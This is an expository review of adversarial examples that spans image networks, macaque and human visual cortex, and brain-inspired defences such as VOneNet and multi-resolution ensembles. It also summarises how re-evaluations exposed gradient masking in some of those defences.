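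The next step was to control several sites together. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques. On the first day they showed the monkey some 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust network to the responses and altered new photographs to produce a chosen pattern of activity. They showed these on the second day. If Δ is the list of changes at all the sites and û is the chosen direction (a list of length 1), then

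intended change = Δ · û, and unintended change = Δ − (Δ · û)û.

In one test, Gaziv and colleagues tried to excite one site out of seven. The targeted site, which normally fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second, reached an average of 514, while the other sites changed little. Across more complicated patterns, the intended change averaged 2.7σ, where about 4σ covers a site's whole normal range. This was about 2.5 times the unintended change, but only because they divided the unintended change by the square root of the number of other directions. With ten sites there are nine other directions, so the full unintended change was three times as large as the figure they used, or about 3.2σ. The intended change was therefore larger than any one side effect, but the side effects together were as large as the intended change. The side effects partly cancelled when the researchers averaged over several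 pictures.

The researchers could barely see the alterations, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, in which case an attacker could change the neurons' activity a great deal while barely changing the percept. IT also contains roughly 10 million neurons, so control over ten sites is weak evidence of control over the rest. In simulations, no single perturbation worked on every photograph, and the researchers had to compute a new one for each, which would make an attack harder in practice.

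Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence that activity in IT affects what an animal reports. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, used a model to choose where in IT to apply a weak current while two macaques matched a picture to one of two alternatives. Sites where the model predicted larger shifts in the monkeys' choices tended to produce larger shifts (correlation 0.53). In a second experiment, with one monkey, stimulation shifted choices in the intended direction, though the statistical evidence was modest. So later brain areas do not correct every local disturbance. However, a current excites many neighbouring neurons at once, and the pictures came from series that changed gradually from one alternative to the other, where a small disturbance could change the choice. These results do not show whether altered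 images can also shift people's reports, which researchers have since tested on human viewers.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

Guo and Gaziv both relied on robust networks. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. The researchers fitted both networks to the same sites in areas of macaque IT that respond to faces, and the networks predicted the sites' responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each network to make a series of 11 images from each of ten photographs, designed to raise a site's firing in even steps.

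| Correlation between intended and measured firing | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey, five sites | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey, five sites | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The robust network changed the outlines of faces, while the standard one mostly changed textures such as hair and fur. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, extends the finding to a robust self-attention network.

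*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict neurons' responses to photographs well but fail to control those neurons. Natural photographs vary a lot in coarse features and little in fine ones, so a model can give a fine feature far too much weight without losing much accuracy on photographs. The error becomes serious when someone uses the model to design an image. The paper also summarizes a larger evaluation by the same group, in which models that failed to control neurons tended to produce fine-grained patterns that had little effect.

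Suppose a neuron responds only to the first of two features, a coarse one, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the fitted model's weights are (1, 3). If the features vary independently across photographs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, the model's predictions still correlate at 0.99 with the neuron's responses. To excite the neuron, the researchers move the image one unit in the direction of the model's weights, (1, 3)/√10. The model predicts a rise of √10, or about 3.2, but the neuron's response rises by only 1/√10, or about 0.32, a tenth of the prediction. The same model would correctly predict the effect of an image that another network had changed only in the coarse feature. Similarly, the larger evaluation found models that could predict the effects of other models' images but not make effective images themselves.

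In the earlier attacks on people, a weak effect from pictures designed on standard networks may partly reflect a poor choice of the direction in which to change the pictures, so it does not establish how sensitive human vision is.

### Human brain imaging

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked networks fitted to existing fMRI recordings from four people. At an L2 budget of 5, which their pilot tests suggested was too small for people to notice, attacks on standard networks drastically changed the predicted responses of brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. Attacks designed on one standard network had little effect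 on another. Attacks on robust networks required larger changes to the image, but they transferred better between networks and made sense to a viewer, for instance by making part of a picture look more like a face.

They infer that the standard models are poor guides to the brain, but this assumes that real responses would barely move. Guo and colleagues' results weaken that assumption, since changes of about this size moved IT sites substantially. A voxel may be steadier than a site because it pools a great many neurons, but the 2025 study made no new brain measurements to test this. In their conference abstract *Robustness aligns the local coding axes of artificial and biological vision*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2026) report that models did better in closed-loop tests on macaque and human data when their sensitive directions were shared by other models. They do not give the size of the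 advantage.

Other groups have tested images on people directly, without limiting how much the images could change. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) started from random noise and optimized images for five visual regions. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded most to the images designed for them, but the difference was reliable in only three regions for one person and one region for the other. Images designed using an average across four people also worked on four new people, reliably in three regions, so an attacker may not need recordings from the person targeted. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated images also changed activity as predicted in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, again in new participants. Activation alone does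 not show that the images changed what anyone felt.

Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in 2024. They fitted a model based on GPT, a language model, to people's fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They then used it to select new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the language network, the set of brain areas that process language. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The researchers selected whole sentences, so they did not test the effect of small changes to a sentence, and stronger brain activity in response to an odd sentence does not mean the reader has made a mistake.

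## Whether the brain is immune or only hard to attack, 2023 to 2026

Small changes to a picture can strongly alter the firing of neurons in the visual system, yet in experiments in 2018 and 2023, pictures made to fool neural networks affected people only slightly. There may be no small changes that fool people as badly as they fool networks, or the attacks may have been too poor to find them.

### What a failed attack on a person shows

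An attacker can use a network's own weights to design a white-box attack on it, but can attack a person only by transfer, using changes designed on a network that stands in for the person. Part of the allowed change is wasted wherever the stand-in and the person respond to different things. A failed attack may only show that the stand-in was a bad match, so every measurement of human vulnerability made this way is a lower bound.

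Tests that use transfer attacks can greatly underestimate vulnerability. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2017, a transfer attack designed on a standard network made a robust network look almost immune when it was not. The early attacks on human viewers were also designed on standard networks, so they may have underestimated human vulnerability too.

An attacker can get some direct information by asking people about altered pictures. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, adjusted pictures during the experiment according to each participant's answers. Participants saw an original and an altered version, then a copy of one of them, and said which it matched. The program explored a small set of directions of change supplied by a robust network. The experiment measured when people could tell two pictures apart, not when they misidentified one, but the method would work with other tasks.

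This is still far from having a gradient. The simplest way to estimate one from a person's answers is to change one pixel value at a time, which takes 150,528 trials for a 224 by 224 colour picture. At three seconds a trial, a single step would take more than five days without a break, even if the person never answered carelessly. More efficient searches need fewer trials, but a search limited to directions chosen by a network again depends on how well the network matches the person.

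### Attacks designed on a robust model

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tried a better stand-in for the brain. They designed attacks on four versions of the network ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Most of the attacks started from photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Across the experiments, 119 people recruited online saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose one of the nine labels with no time limit.

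The network trained with a budget of 3 gave the best results. With an attack budget of 30, its untargeted attacks stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. Its targeted attacks made people choose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Attacks designed on the standard network had almost no effect at the same budget.

Two comparisons show that the direction of the change mattered. Random noise of length 30 does little to stop people recognizing objects, and blending the photograph with one of the target animal, with the change limited to the same length, did not make people choose the target. The untargeted attacks worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect didn't depend on a very short glimpse. Targeted attacks on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media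 succeeded 55% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested the untargeted attacks on a second robust network, trained separately from the one used to design the attacks. This is the fairest comparison with people, because both faced a transfer attack. People typically needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did to make errors at the same rate. This gap is much smaller than the one between people and standard networks, and designing the attacks on a better stand-in for people might narrow it further.

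These results are the closest that experiments on human perception have come to the third claim, that almost any input lies close to one that causes an error. The altered pictures are close to the originals only in a loose sense. A budget of 30 is ten times the one used to train the most effective network, and it changes each value by about 20 of 255 levels on average (root mean square). It is still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130. Changes of this size are visible, so one could dispute whether the altered picture still shows the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every picture has such a neighbour, and whether one exists for every other category.

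### Why errors might have to be close

A mathematical argument suggests that errors may lie much closer than this, whether or not anyone can find them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with the fact that networks misclassify some noisy pictures. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation σ changes every value of a picture, and that the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

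d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33. With noise of 0.1 (about 25 of 255 levels), the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23.

The noise, added to 150,528 values, has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, nearly 170 times the distance to the error. Both figures can be right because the noise spreads over every possible direction. It typically moves the picture by only about 0.1 in any one direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary can be at most 2.33 such steps away.

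Real boundaries are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If a fixed classifier gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, then by this theorem at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean picture. A flat boundary is the safest possible shape. In the example, half of the noisy pictures have an error within 0.23. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had explored a similar link on simple artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. When Ford and colleagues attacked real networks, they found errors near clean photographs at roughly the distances the formula predicts, although a robust network's errors were somewhat farther away.

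People also misread noisy pictures, but the argument may not apply to them because, unlike a fixed classifier, they don't always give the same answer to the same picture. Someone who blinks or presses the wrong button makes a mistake that has nothing to do with the picture. Gaziv and colleagues corrected for such lapses, estimating their rate from how often each person failed to tell a blue circle from a blue triangle. If all of a person's errors were lapses, no picture would reliably cause an error, and the theorem would not imply that any errors were nearby.

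The theorem therefore applies only to systematic errors, meaning errors that a particular picture would cause most of the time. The distance stays small even if such errors are very rare.

| Share of noisy copies that cause a systematic error (noise of 0.1) | At least half of the noisy copies lie this close to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |
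| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.1 |

Half of the noisy copies can be more than 3 away from any error only if a person systematically misreads fewer than about one in 10¹⁹⁷ of them. No experiment could distinguish that rate from zero. But the true rate may be that low for a clear photograph of a cat, because the noise would have to form something like a convincing dog by chance. The theorem therefore shows only that people have errors close to noisy pictures if they systematically misread such pictures at a measurable rate.

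### What networks accept as a cat

The case for a real difference between people and networks starts from the range of pictures that each would accept as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled the pictures that a network accepts with high confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% sure of the chosen label (80% for ImageNet networks), and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary in, using a measure called the participation ratio:

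dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance in direction j. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives k.

The pictures that a standard ImageNet network classified as a given category varied along more than 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of a single ImageNet category varied along about 20. The number was similarly large for pictures that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, matched to a given caption, whether that caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or random letters. The pictures looked like static.

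A simplified model shows why this would make a network easy to attack. Take a random picture in a space of D dimensions and a set of accepted pictures that extends in only d of them. The expected squared distance between the two includes the term

(D − d) / 6.

The squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and the squared distance to a set grows by this amount for every direction in which the set does not extend. A set that extends in nearly every direction is therefore close to everything. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for sets that filled the space.

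Results from 18 CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation. The more robust networks accepted a narrower range of pictures, and a random starting picture was farther from that range. Even for the most robust network, the range had a dimension of about 250, compared with about 10 for the photographs. The sampled pictures were recognizable only for a few categories with the lowest dimensions, such as deer (80) and dog (133). The link between robustness and a narrower range is a correlation, and adversarial training may cause both.

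The comparison with people is less secure, because the figure of 20 describes only photographs, and people also recognize cats in drawings, in photographic negatives and through heavy static. Researchers would probably get a much higher number if they could sample the images people accept as cats the way they sample a network's, starting from noise. Gaziv and colleagues started some of their targeted attacks from pure noise, and people chose the intended animal about 70% of the time after a change of at most 30. Pure noise has a variance of 1/12 in each direction, or 12,544 in total. If the added patterns contribute another 900 (the square of 30), spread over 20 directions, the formula gives a dimension of about 4,300.

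That estimate is rough, and it may understate how much more vulnerable the networks are than people. The participants had to pick one of nine animals, and some of the altered noise did not look much like its target. Standard networks also confidently classify plain static as a cat after a slight change, while people do not confidently see one. So a difference probably remains, but its size is unknown.

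### How closely robust models match people

How much the human results understate people's vulnerability depends partly on how well robust models match human vision. Attacks test whether a network reacts to changes that people ignore. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the reverse, whether networks ignore changes that matter to people. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity as a natural picture at a chosen stage of a network. The result, a model metamer, is a different picture that the network processes in almost the same way from that stage on. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would recognize the natural picture's object in the metamer.

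Feather and colleagues generated images, called metamers, that produced nearly the same activity in a chosen stage of a network as a natural picture did. When the metamers matched the late stages of ten standard networks, people choosing from 16 categories did little better than guessing. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were clearly easier to recognize, though still harder than natural pictures. Training on random noise of the same size gave no such benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which could be due to chance).

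Much of the mismatch seems specific to each network. People tended to recognize a network's metamers when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers designed on several networks at once are easier for people to recognize, except when the networks are robust transformers. An attack designed on several networks should likewise rely less on the quirks of any one of them, which was the aim of the 2018 attack on ten networks.

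Another test makes two networks disagree and lets people decide between them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from noise and searched for pictures that network A puts in one category and network B in another. In its simplest form, the score they raised was

min { P_A(first category), P_B(second category) },

which is high only if both networks are confident. At least one of them must be wrong, so the researchers can make the picture without first deciding what it shows. Thirty people then rated pictures of digits and sixty rated small pictures of objects, judging how likely each category was to be present.

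The networks that best predicted these ratings had learned what pictures in each category tend to look like, either in addition to or instead of learning to tell categories apart. Two adversarially trained networks ranked next for objects and did about as well as the best network on the controversial pictures alone. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, repeated the test with four much stronger robust networks. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the networks disagree, so that one would label it "lion", for example, and the other "race car". All the pictures had object-like forms, some easy to recognize and others ambiguous or hard to describe. Sixty people, ten per picture, chose between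 the same two labels with no time limit.

Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another network. These figures are less bad than they sound, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers. Each human answer matched exactly one of them, so their average had to be 50%. One network could still have scored much higher than the others. In simulations where people saw as one of the networks did, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The actual scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

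Seventeen other robust networks provide a better measure because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If some answers reflect a shared way of seeing and the rest are random guesses, the shared way of seeing accounts for about 35% of answers when comparing a network with a person, and 63% when comparing two people. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures because robust networks disagreed about them, not because people did, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

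A network can differ from people this much and still guide an attack on them, because the attack needs only some features that both respond to. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) provides further evidence of such an overlap. It describes 19,952 images of handwritten digits made to lie on a network's boundary between two digits, such as 3 and 5. The 246 people who judged them also gave varied answers. But an attack designed on a network will miss any features that only people respond to. An attack designed on a closer model of human vision would probably achieve the 2023 results with a budget below 30.

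Each person's visual system may have quirks that other people's lack, as individual networks do. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such quirks, since changing a network's training or design removed many of them. Testing this in people would require designing pictures using one person's visual system and showing them to others. If the others saw nothing unusual, the weakness would be that person's alone, and attacks designed to work on people in general would not have revealed it.

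## Defences copied from the brain, 2019 to 2026

Changing an image's pixels by a few brightness levels can make a standard network fail, though people hardly notice the change. Several groups have therefore tried to make networks more robust by copying parts of the visual system. Most have copied the primary visual cortex, or V1. The main alternative is adversarial training, which takes a lot of computing and protects best against the kind of attack used in training.

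### A model of V1 in front of a network

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*). The better a network's activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate the network remained under weak white-box attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then built this resemblance into VOneNet, which replaces the first stage of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 and trains only the later layers on images.

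The V1 model first passes the picture through a bank of filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The mix of filters is based on measurements from primates. Half the channels then set negative responses to zero, roughly as V1's "simple cells" do. The other half imitate "complex cells" and measure how strong the stripes are, whatever their exact position. Finally, the model adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response, because real neurons' responses vary in about this way when an animal sees the same picture repeatedly.

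| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Correct under white-box attack | Correct on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures | Correct on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneNet nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks were very weak. The strongest changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level, while the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is eight.

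Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 model at 8 levels on CIFAR-10, using a small network. Under projected gradient descent, it got 9.5% of answers right, compared with 31.5% for an adversarially trained network and none for a standard one. Su and Kempe also replaced the V1 model, whose filters imitate monkey neurons, with wavelets and plain noise of uniform strength. Wavelets are general-purpose mathematical filters that split a picture into patterns of different sizes, and they have no basis in monkey data. One wavelet version got 20.7% right under the same attack, with almost the same accuracy on clean pictures as the V1 model (56.3% against 58.7%).

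*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about networks with this kind of front end. Its tests included corruptions such as blur and static, so the two papers may partly measure different things.

### Noise as protection and as camouflage

Noise accounts for much of VOneNet's resistance to attack, and removing it lowered accuracy under white-box attack by 30.6 points. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's improvement, so the filters and the noise work better together than separately. More than half of the gain remained when Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during the attack, so training with noise had made the later layers more robust.

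Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how noise contributes to robustness. With noise, a single picture produces a cloud of possible responses instead of a fixed one. If an attack moves the cloud only slightly, the clean and attacked clouds overlap, and later layers can barely separate them. Adversarial training instead keeps the effect of a small change small as it passes through the layers.

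If a unit's noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an attack shifts its average response by 0.5, even an ideal observer can tell an attacked response from a clean one only 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If the attack shifts 100 such units with independent noise, the observer is right more than 99% of the time, so noise protects only against small attacks. Noise also hides equally small real differences between objects, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The 2021 study found the same trade-off in networks that recognized 793 spoken words, where a medium amount of noise added to a simulated inner ear gave the most protection.

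Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is. The gradient comes out differently on each run, so an attacker who computes it only once may step in a useless direction. This is a form of gradient masking, the fault behind several failed defences in 2018. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore calls for adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence. An attacker can counter noise by averaging the gradient over many runs. Dapello and colleagues averaged over ten in their 2020 tests.

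Su and Kempe's results show how much the choice of attack matters. Under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, the V1 model got 27.6% of answers correct, slightly more than the adversarially trained network's 26.2%. Testing with AutoAttack alone would have missed the fall to 9.5%. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the stages before the cortex. It leaves out the noise, so its networks are easier to test fairly.

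### Training networks to match recordings

Instead of designing a model of V1 by hand, researchers can use recordings to shape what a network learns. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 grey photographs and recorded from about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. Single responses were too noisy to use directly, so they fitted a model to the recordings and used its predictions. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the predicted patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures while also matching these similarities, by minimizing

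L = L_task + α · Σ [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ^mouse)]².

L_task is the ordinary classification loss. Sᵢⱼ^mouse is the similarity of photographs i and j in the mouse data, and Sᵢⱼ^network is their similarity in the network's activity. The sum runs over pairs of photographs and grows as the two sets of similarities diverge, and α sets how much the sum counts relative to the classification loss. Arctanh stretches the scale near its ends, so the penalty for giving two photographs a similarity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 is about 50 times the penalty for 0.05 instead of 0. Sᵢⱼ^network is a weighted average over five layers, because V1 does not correspond to any one layer of the network. Training also sets these weights, and usually puts nearly all the weight on one layer.

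Training with the mouse data raised accuracy at the highest level of random noise from about 20% to about 50%. It improved accuracy against adversarial attacks much less.

| Training | Median change needed to cause an error (largest change to any value, of 255 levels) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.64 |
| Similarities from another image network | 0.71 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.77 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.87 |
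| Adversarial training | 7.4 |

More than half of the small improvement remained after the similarities were shuffled, which removed their connection to the photographs. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on what the mice's neurons had encoded.

In 2021, Shahd Safarani and colleagues used macaque recordings more directly, training a network to predict V1 responses as well as classify pictures. The added task made the network more accurate on corrupted pictures. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that such networks responded more to the important parts of a picture and less to irrelevant disturbances.

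Joel Dapello and colleagues moved on to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) in 2022. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025), networks trained to match monkey IT became more robust and behaved more like people. But Guo and colleagues found individual IT sites slightly more sensitive to small changes than the units of robust networks, so copying single neurons exactly might not beat adversarial training.

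### Coarse patterns explain part of the gain

Mice have blurry vision, so a network trained to match their brains may simply learn to ignore fine detail. Vision scientists describe detail by its spatial frequency, the number of cycles of light and dark in a given distance. Outlines and large patches have low frequencies, while fine textures and pixel-level noise have high ones.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* by combining the coarse content of one picture with the fine content of another and checking which picture the network's label matched. The label matched the coarse content much more often for the network trained on mouse data than for a standard one. Fooling the mouse-trained network also took a larger change, 3.09 levels on average instead of 1.34. These figures come from targeted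 attacks, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

They also found that plain blurring works as a defence. A blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels shrinks a pattern of frequency f (in cycles per pixel) by a factor of

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

A blur of 1.5 pixels preserves 64% of the strength of a coarse pattern that repeats every ten pixels, but only 2% of a fine pattern that repeats about every three. An attacker has to use coarse patterns instead, which need larger changes to cause an error. But too much blur also removes detail that the network needs.

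Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, replaced the mouse data with a comparison of the photographs' pixels, which correlated at 0.83 with the similarities predicted from mouse V1. They kept the 2019 loss but set the similarities to values near 1 for pairs with very similar pixels, near −1 for pairs that were nearly negatives of each other, and 0 for the rest. The resulting networks resisted random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as those trained on mouse data, but both kinds of network failed against a third attack, SimBA. None of these attacks used the attacked network's gradients, so the two kinds of training might still differ under a white-box attack.

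The explanation works less well for monkeys, whose eyesight is much sharper. Relative to the size of the photographs in the experiments, monkey V1 neurons prefer patterns about six times finer than mouse V1 neurons do. The network trained on monkey data showed only a weak preference for coarse content, yet the average change needed to fool it still rose from 1.93 to 2.64 levels. VOneNet fits the explanation even less well, since removing its filters for fine detail lowered its accuracy under white-box attack by 3.8 points. Monkey V1 may therefore contribute something besides blur, although nobody has shown what.

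### Copying the spread of activity

Another approach copies a statistical property of a whole population of neurons. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded from about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and broke their activity into independent patterns, ordered by how much each varied from picture to picture. The variance of the nth pattern was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the hundredth pattern had about a tenth of the variance of the tenth. According to their theory, if the variance fell off more slowly than this, tiny changes to a picture could cause large changes in activity. If it fell off much faster, the neurons would represent less detail.

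Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks to have the same 1/n property. They added a penalty that grows as the ratio of each pattern's variance to its 1/n target moves away from 1, with an extra term if the variance is too high. The networks resisted attacks much better than standard ones, without training on attacked images. But the researchers tested them only on handwritten digits and describe the results as "nowhere near" the best available.

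*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared 40 networks and suggests that a steep fall in variance is only a small part of robustness. When two networks had the same design, the robust one usually had the steeper fall. Across all 40, however, the correlation with robustness was weak (0.36) and depended on how the researchers chose the layer to compare with V1.

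### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the boldest recent claim in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which took its idea from eye movements. People's eyes make tiny jumps even when they stare at one point, and larger movements bring an object to parts of the retina where vision is more or less sharp. The brain therefore receives a stream of slightly different views, whereas an ordinary network gets one sharp picture.

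Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network receives four copies of each picture, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, scaled back up to the same size. Each copy has its own random noise, small shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour. The second part of the defence, which has no particular biological model, uses the network's intermediate layers. They found that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog. They therefore combined the predictions of several layers, using a rule called CrossMax that stops one very confident layer from deciding the result.

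They reported accuracies under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, at a budget of 8 levels and without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with those of the best adversarially trained networks, and the CIFAR-100 result was better. An attack without a size limit also produced recognizable pictures of the target category, as attacks on robust models usually do, and they took this as a sign of real robustness.

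In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and found that most of its apparent strength came from gradient masking. They first tested the original attack on a network modified so that every picture was certain to have a misclassified picture nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages.

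| Attack, at 8 levels | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed on a copy that averages the layers' votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient also averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further adjustments, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

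The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came when the attackers replaced CrossMax with a simple average while designing the attack. CrossMax had made the gradient nearly useless to an attacker but had not removed the model's errors. Combining this attack with a second team's brought the final figures to 10.9% and 13.6%.

The first version of the re-evaluation contained an error that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The re-evaluation also left some claims untested. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported about 78% and 51% for versions with some adversarial training, but had not released those networks.

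In their own comparisons, the best adversarially trained networks of August 2024 reached about 73% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. The corrected results for the multi-resolution defence are far lower, and no other defence described here has come close to adversarial training at this budget. Copying the brain has so far helped mainly against random noise and very small attacks. One practical advantage is that training does not require a new attack at every step.

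### Whether robust networks are closer to the brain

If brain-like networks tend to be more robust, robust networks might also be more brain-like, and early results supported this. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues found that three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses better than any of the 27 others they tested. Kong and colleagues confirmed the link with different recordings, finding a correlation of 0.77 between a network's accuracy under attack and how well it predicted macaque V1 responses.

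Qian and colleagues found no such advantage in later visual areas. They used recordings of 100 V4 and IT neurons from each of two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the weighted sum of the neurons' responses that best separated the two. This sum gives every picture a score, showing, for example, how closely the response to a particular boat resembles the response to a car. They scored the pictures in the same way for each network. Their measure, decision variable correlation, is the correlation between the network's scores and the macaque's within each category, corrected for noise.

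| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 standard networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Among standard networks, those that classified ImageNet pictures more accurately were less similar to the monkeys.

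The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different brain areas and different measures. The earlier studies used regression, which fits whatever combination of a network's features best predicts a neuron's activity. Features that the neuron doesn't share don't lower the network's score, since the regression can leave them out. Decision variable correlation instead compares the features that matter most for telling two categories apart.

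Suppose a network has two independent features, a and b, that vary equally within each category, and b separates cats from dogs twice as well as a. The network's best score for telling cats from dogs is a + 2b. If a monkey's neurons carry only a, regression can predict their responses perfectly from the network. But the monkey's score is a, and its correlation with the network's score is 1/√5, or about 0.45.

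The exact values are uncertain because the data come from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each. The result also concerns differences between whole pictures, whereas adversarial training changes how a network responds to small changes in a single picture. A network could become more like a brain in its response to small changes without becoming more like one in how it represents differences between whole pictures. This may be why robust networks are better than standard ones for designing images that control IT neurons.

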